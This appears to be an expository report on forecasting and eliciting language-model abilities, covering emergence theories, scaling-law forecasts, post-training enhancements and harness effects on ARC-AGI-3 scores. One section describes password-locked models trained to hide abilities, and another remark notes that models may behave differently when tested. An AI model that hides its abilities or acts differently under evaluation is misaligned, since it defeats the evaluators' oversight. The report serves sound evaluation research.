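The evidence from real language is weaker. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most tokens depend on many units, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had no repeated training runs at the same size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.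 Still, newer results support the idea that averages hide jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured.

If the theory is right, a developer who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast how large a model must be to learn that skill. This would be easier for a known skill, such as adding numbers, than for one that nobody has thought to look for.

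### Pieces that connect

The quanta theory treats skills as independent. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied what happens when separate pieces of knowledge connect. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which things can have which properties, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't.

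The models learned in stages. They produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, their ability to match subjects, verbs and objects went from almost zero to perfect, and the loss dropped on every task. Shortly afterwards, they became much better at putting scrambled sentences in order. Learning which descriptions fit which things was more gradual and came after roughly 10,000 steps.

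The researchers used percolation, the mathematics of how scattered links form a connected whole, to explain the start of this last stage. Each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins any two that appear together in the training data. With only a few lines, the dots form small clusters. Beyond a critical number of lines, most of the clusters merge into one, and the model can infer pairs that were not in its training data. For example, from statements that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men are stoic, it can infer that a lawyer may be stoic.

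The critical number of lines is about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 100 things and 400 properties, it is about 200 out of 40,000. The theory predicts that a language with four times as many properties needs twice as much training before the change, and Lubana and colleagues found this for matching descriptions to things. For putting sentences containing descriptions in order, however, the training needed grew eightfold. They have no explanation for this, and the figure changed again when they doubled the number of things. So even in a language they had designed, they could predict when the model would learn the underlying structure but not when it could use that structure for a task.

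### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same design and data can still differ, because a number called the seed determines the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size and plot the results as a single curve. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

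At many sizes, the models did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model per size could get a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the seeds. The distribution did change abruptly between two and three layers, since no two-layer model succeeded and some three-layer models did. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum size for the skill, which is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

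A small model's failure to learn a skill is therefore poor evidence that models of its size cannot learn it. If one training run in five succeeds, a developer who trains a single model has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and even five runs will all fail about a third of the time.

The researchers could not afford to train a large language model from scratch many times, so they retrained part of an existing one. They took the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better.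 A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with loss, so the scoring rule did not create them. Loss on the training text, however, varied little and formed a single group, so models with almost the same loss on that text can differ in what they can do. The experiment provides little evidence about knowledge of law or physics, because the models near zero had failed to learn how to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Retraining a damaged model also may not be much like training a new one.

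In another of their experiments, small transformers trained on identical data behaved in opposite ways. They learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models got everything right and some got everything wrong.

### Forecasting the date

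Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which form earlier. Howe (2026) used this to predict when individual models would acquire induction in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. A model counted as having the ability once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

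The alarm went off when the score of a previous-token head in the first layer passed a fixed threshold. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

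Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the other runs fell within it. The forecast cut the maximum error to about 150 steps, a real but modest improvement on the 875 steps possible when guessing the midpoint of the known range, 5,650 to 7,400. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models. It was right for 10 out of 10 models with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 out of 10 that learned a different artificial language.

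To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction. In ten runs with induction blocked, the previous-token head still formed, and all ten gave false alarms.

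Requiring two signals at the same check, the previous-token head and the first signs of better copying, fixed the problem. The combined rule gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in either language. On ten models that did acquire induction in the harder language, the order of the warnings exactly matched the order in which the models acquired it, and the median warning came 1,900 steps ahead.

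The fixed interval of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the size of each parameter adjustment made the gap between alarm and ability 2.3 times as long. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, and this proportion was more stable than the fixed interval. A new rule based on it was right for all five models in a further test. Nobody has explained the proportion, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for another ability.

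### Larger models

Howe's forecasts concern very small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Previous-token heads also formed before induction in checkpoints from three families of somewhat larger open models, with up to about a billion parameters. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2, for example, had the previous-token head but could not copy. These checkpoints can't test the forecasts, because the developers released only one run for each set-up.

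It is harder to say whether large language models grok. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most of them see each piece of text about once, while the networks in the original experiments saw the same examples thousands of times, so the definition of grokking has to change. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* by tracking which phrases a model had already seen in training. For five kinds of grammatical rule, they found a delay before the model applied the rule more generally, and its internal representation of grammar changed during that delay. This is similar to grokking, but it does not show that abilities such as programming arise in the same way.

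For large models, the best-documented abrupt change is still the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues estimate that it happens in the first 1% or 2% of training, so it gives no warning of abilities that appear near the end. Researchers have evidence of internal mechanisms for only a handful of other abilities. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested for such mechanisms. Du and colleagues derived their loss thresholds from test scores, which do not identify what changed inside the models.

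To use Howe's method on a frontier model, a developer would need to know which circuit comes before the ability in question, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that worry people. The developer would also need repeated runs to calibrate the forecast, and runs in which the ability is blocked to count false alarms. Howe notes that frontier developers have a single run and no blocked versions to compare it with. They could make blocked versions by removing the relevant training data, but they would first have to decide which ability to look for.

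## Abilities gained or discovered after training

Even a developer who could watch every circuit form during training would not know everything the model can do, because people keep adding to its abilities afterwards. Some methods adjust the parameters slightly. Others leave the parameters alone and change the prompt, the number of attempts or the software around the model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call all of these methods "post-training enhancements", although several involve no further training.

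### What people add to a finished model

The simplest way to improve a trained model's answers is to add a sentence to the prompt. A model asked only for the answer to a long word problem must produce it without written working. Asking the model to think step by step makes it write down intermediate results, which it can use in later steps because its output becomes part of the text it works from. The answer is then about ten times as long and more often right, especially in mathematics. Larger models gain more from this than smaller ones, so a developer who tried it only on a small model might wrongly dismiss it.

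Fine-tuning continues a model's training on example prompts paired with good answers. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 instructions that people had carried out, then trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. A version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three benchmarks but showed no gain on many others.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers if a program can check its solutions, as with sums that have a known result or code that has tests. The model attempts each problem, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a simple version in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, they fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts,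 and they repeated this 50 times. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Training can also improve skills it did not target. For example, Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack software to general progress in programming and reasoning.

A developer can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing one. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, discards attempts that fail the example tests in the problem. With a million attempts per problem, its 300-million-parameter version outperformed the 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand attempts, although the larger model had taken about 100 times as much training compute. Generating many answers only helps if there is a good way to choose among them.

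A model can use tools for tasks it does badly on its own. The model writes a command, for example to do a calculation or search the web. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the full-size GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge.

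A harness can also run several copies of a model as agents that divide the work or check each other. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes such a system, built around the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for a competition on visual puzzles. Independent agents wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, so the score does not show how much the extra agents contributed.

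### Gains expressed as training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. They take a model trained with compute C, add an enhancement and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

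In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters to solve mathematical word problems, and fine-tuned a copy, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This beat the 175-billion-parameter model, which had the same fine-tuning but no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26.

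| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
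| Agent that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. These are rough figures for particular tasks, drawn from other people's experiments. A very high gain can mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. InstructGPT's gain in following instructions was above 3,900, but the measure was how often people preferred its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it to improve. The ratio is also meaningless for tasks such as running code, which no model can do without a harness. Multiplying the gains together would probably overstate their combined effect, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further technique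 adds less.

Those estimates date from the era of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. It estimated how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed in its initial training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times the initial training compute from the extra training and longer answers combined.

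Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how much post-training can improve a model. They collected scores for thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of initial training compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceeded. Models without post-training were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but well below it on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions. Post-training seems to add little knowledge but to make models much better at using what they know.

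On four of the six benchmarks, the ceiling on what a given amount of compute could achieve changed little from one period to the next. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising as developers' methods improved. Old estimates of the ceiling are therefore more reliable for knowledge than for mathematics.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

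The setups differ mainly in memory. Models of this kind write private reasoning before each move. The standard harness, which is the same for all developers, discards this reasoning and carries forward only the notes the model saved. The adapted harness keeps the reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. Staff who read its attempts noticed that it was working out each game from scratch at every move. The harness was also deleting the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When staff kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to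 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and the same article recommends its own programming interface. But ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested the next model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
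|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did almost as well without reasoning as with it when it used the adapted harness. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on the reasoning setting, and was lower with a little reasoning than with none. The best adapted run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000, so a bigger budget can't explain the difference.

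Anyone following progress on this test has to check which setup produced each score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain for eight weeks and came from the model rather than the harness. The setup also changes which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72% in that list, while Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness.

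A score therefore depends on the harness, reasoning setting and budget as well as the model. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapted one because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

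Greenblatt and colleagues offer a criterion for prompts that helps decide which figure counts as the model's own ability. Under this criterion, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of translating single words, for example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a dictionary. If the same criterion applies to harnesses, GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability to solve all the games, because a record of its own reasoning contains only rules that it worked out itself.

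Tools are a harder case. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Separating the two matters when comparing models with people who had no computer, but it matters much less to someone worried about misuse, because a person who can run a model can usually let it run code as well.

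### Why a failed test proves little

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, unless luck or a leaked answer explains the result. But a model that fails may still have the ability, because testers may not have found the right combination of prompt, harness and budget to bring it out. They can reduce this uncertainty through elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance, but they normally can't check how much they have missed.

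To test whether hidden abilities can be recovered, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. For the programming task, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters. Without the password, the resulting "password-locked" model performed about as badly at programming as the weak one. The researchers then tried to recover its programming ability without the password.

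On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Fine-tuning on MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

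Other attempts were less successful. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model's performance stayed below its full level no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Demonstrations from a field that had not been locked restored little of the locked abilities. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the ability to program but worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model rarely reached a correct answer that training could reinforce.

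These results are encouraging for abilities that experts can demonstrate. They are less encouraging for an ability beyond any human expert, because nobody could write the demonstrations and testers would have to rely on the model succeeding occasionally by itself. A password is also a simple kind of lock. Small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, and an ability hidden for some natural reason might be harder still to unlock. The experiment also does not cover what a model could do with new tools.

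Davidson and colleagues therefore treat the result of a test for dangerous abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A test that finds no such ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger when testers try harder to elicit the ability. If they fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, give it the tools an attacker would have and still find nothing, the ability is much less likely to be present than if they had tried only a few plain prompts.

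### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and what it does in use. It arises partly because users try prompts, tools and data that the testers did not have. A system can also do worse in use than in tests. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested.

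Elicitation can't reveal abilities that nobody thought to measure. A written chemistry exam, for example, does not test whether a model can run a laboratory. Davidson and colleagues describe how Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to a robot that handles liquids. Given an instruction as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could search the web, plan a procedure and write the code for the robot. It synthesised several substances.

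The choice of what to record matters even within a single test. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. Because it counted actions as well as completed levels, it found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Staff also read the records of play and found that the model had invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves, which no score measured. Reading such records is a good way to notice unexpected abilities, but it reveals only those that the chosen tasks call for.

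### How long a test result stays valid

A finding that a model has an ability should hold as long as someone can reproduce the test setup, but a finding that it lacks one can become false without any change to the model's parameters. ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July 2026, and by 29 July OpenAI had published the two settings that nearly tripled the same model's score on the public games.

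Many people could make such a finding false. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, and found that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model of that size, that is less than $500,000 and sometimes less than $5,000. Far more organisations can afford to improve such a model than to train one, and the inspector may never hear of the improvement.

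A useful certificate therefore lists the harness, the tools, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the elicitation methods that the testers tried. A change in any of these is a reason to test again, and so is the arrival of a new technique, in military systems as much as in chatbots. An inspector can also leave a margin for later gains. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a danger threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because there is little data on the combined effect of several enhancements.

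The value of a later test also depends on who holds the model. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can restrict access if a new technique reveals a dangerous ability. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

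## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Developers planning an expensive training run want to know beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. They usually train a series of small models with the same design and mixture of training text but increasing amounts of compute, then extend the trend to the larger model. This method predicts loss well but is much less reliable for scores on particular tasks.

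### The two-stage forecast

Small models often score no better than chance on a hard task, which leaves no trend in the scores to extend. Developers therefore usually go through the loss. In the first stage they fit the loss L to the compute C:

L = a·C⁻ᵇ + c

The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used. In the second stage they fit the score on the task to the loss, often with an S-shaped curve:

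score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. To make the forecast, they calculate the large model's loss from the first formula and put it into the second.

The numbers below are invented. They are based on L = 1.5 + 1.2 × (C/10²⁰)^−0.15 and a test with four options per question, where g is 25%, m is 100%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10.

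| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 27% |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 45% |
| 10²³ | 1.93 | 76% |

A developer who has trained only the first two models can see the loss falling, but the models' scores are just 25% and 27%. Those scores fit a curve that levels off at 30% as well as one that soon climbs to 76%. The second stage also magnifies errors from the first. If the developer overestimates the largest model's loss by 0.1, the forecast score drops from 76% to 58%.

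Careless tuning can make the first stage inaccurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings, such as the size of each parameter adjustment. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations per model size, one that extrapolated poorly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models, with 7.9% of random combinations coming close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size, which distorts the curve.

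The second stage assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. According to research that Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite, this holds across sizes and architectures as long as the training data stays the same. Forecast accuracy also depends on how far the smaller models' compute is from the target's. For one set of models and one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of pass rates from models trained with as little as about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the forecasts used only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

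### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted the loss formula to these smaller models and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own program code.

It also predicted a score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, directly from compute. For each small model it estimated the pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of attempts that worked, and found an approximate power law:

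−mean(ln pass rate) = α·C⁻ᵏ

OpenAI extrapolated this law from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

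This was a real forecast, but of a favourable case. OpenAI used only problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, so there was always a trend to extend. A new ability would be most likely to show up on the problems it excluded. The forecast was also of an average of logarithms, while people usually quote the ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 100% of the time, its ordinary average is about 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

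On another task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. The task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a player had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, took the bet and won. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $89 on average. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model can therefore fit the examples with the wrong rule, that a bet was right if it paid off. Among the earlier models, larger ones perhaps did worse because they were better at picking up this misleading pattern.

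The task came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, and that for most of the winning tasks the decline held across most model families. So a larger model may break a trend that holds across several families of smaller models. OpenAI compares the reversal to a similar result that Wei and colleagues had recently published.

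### Why the wrong answers matter

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each answer is a single choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how testers calculate these scores and found the step that causes the difficulty. Testers keep only the token probabilities for the listed options, rescale them to add up to 1, and award a point if the right option has the highest. The score therefore depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option.

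In this invented example, a larger model gives the right answer twice as much probability as a small one:

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Right option's share of the four | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 45% | 1 |
| Larger, first version | 0.20 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 | 50% | 1 |
| Larger, second version | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.02 | 37% | 0 |

Correctly predicting the rise from 0.10 to 0.20 still wouldn't show whether the larger model would earn the point. In the second version, the larger model has also become more confident in one tempting wrong answer.

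Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with their training compute. On a set of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the listed options, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong.

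Such shifts do not cancel out over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them has enough probability to compete with the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, not just the average. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones vary by several orders of magnitude.

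The Brier score has the same weakness, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer's earlier "mirage" paper used it to make the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappear, but in the 2024 study it did little to restore the link with compute. A smooth curve can therefore still be hard to predict. The study measured correlations in models of up to 13 billion parameters and made no forecasts, so it explains why errors arise but not how large they would be for a frontier model.

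### How many tasks scale reliably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow the loss in a simple way. They used 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On each of the other 28, either larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, the results were very noisy, no trend was visible, or scores stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve. The tasks included well-known benchmarks, so they were not chosen for being hard to predict.

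The pattern also depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, they have to measure loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues used web pages, two training collections appeared equally good for a test of everyday common sense, but one appeared much better when they used program code. On a reading test, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection appeared better.

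They then compared their results on ten tasks with those from another team's study. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which one simple formula fitted well, not the share of forecasts that came true. Performance that follows an S-shaped curve may be predictable once it has begun to rise, and a task with no trend among small models may have one among larger models. The researchers describe the scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice" and expect that better methods could help.

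*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the scores for the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true later losses. The network also used the loss on each token, information that is lost in an average. On families of models that differed in data and design from those used for fitting, the formula's errors were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models. The network was also more accurate than the formula on these unfamiliar families, but it predicts the rest of a run that has already started, which is easier than forecasting the scores of a much larger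 model.

### Public models as a ladder

Most researchers cannot afford to train their own series of models of increasing size. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used models that others had already trained. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and found that three underlying abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

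If S stands for a model's three ability values, the method rests on two equations:

S = θ·ln C + ν

ln(E / (1 − E)) = β·S + α

In the first equation, θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. In the second equation, E is the error rate on the task of interest, and β and α are the same for all families. Researchers can therefore fit one curve to dozens of models from different families, whereas a single family usually has three to five.

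Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-shaped curves, and the method often predicted where scores would rise, using models that scored only slightly above chance. It also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and that prediction depended heavily on programming ability. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newly released models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models.

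But the second equation requires the new model's ability values, which come from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Once someone has run those benchmarks, a forecaster can use the method to estimate what else the model can do. Before training, the forecaster must also use the first equation, which means assuming that the developer will turn compute into ability as efficiently as before. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight from initial training often score lower than models from other families that used less compute. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently.

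### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the case in which every available model is still at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They describe the score at a given loss L with a line that is flat and then climbs:

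score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. They then fit how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + c

To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on checkpoints of an open model family, using MMLU, mathematical word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. On all four, the predicted loss at which the ability appears was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In some cases they needed only models with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. That lead is short compared with the possible error. In the invented table above, the loss falls by about 0.18 between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, so an error of 0.1 would amount to a factor of three or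 four in compute. The method predicts when scores will start to rise but not how high they will go.

Snell and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and the common-sense questions when they scored the probability of the right answer, so a smoother metric would not have solved their problem.

### Giving small models hints

The longest-range results come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They leave the small models unchanged and make the test easier by an adjustable amount. The hint level H is zero for the original test, and they provide help in three ways:

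- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. H is the fraction shown, and the solution leaves out the final answer.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution but hides randomly chosen words. H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Models calculate probabilities from raw scores called logits, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

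Hints make differences between weak models visible. On Delphi, an open ladder of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, scores on grade-school word problems stay near zero until 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of each solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%. More help raises the score along a smooth curve, much as more compute does. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit one formula to both:

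score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

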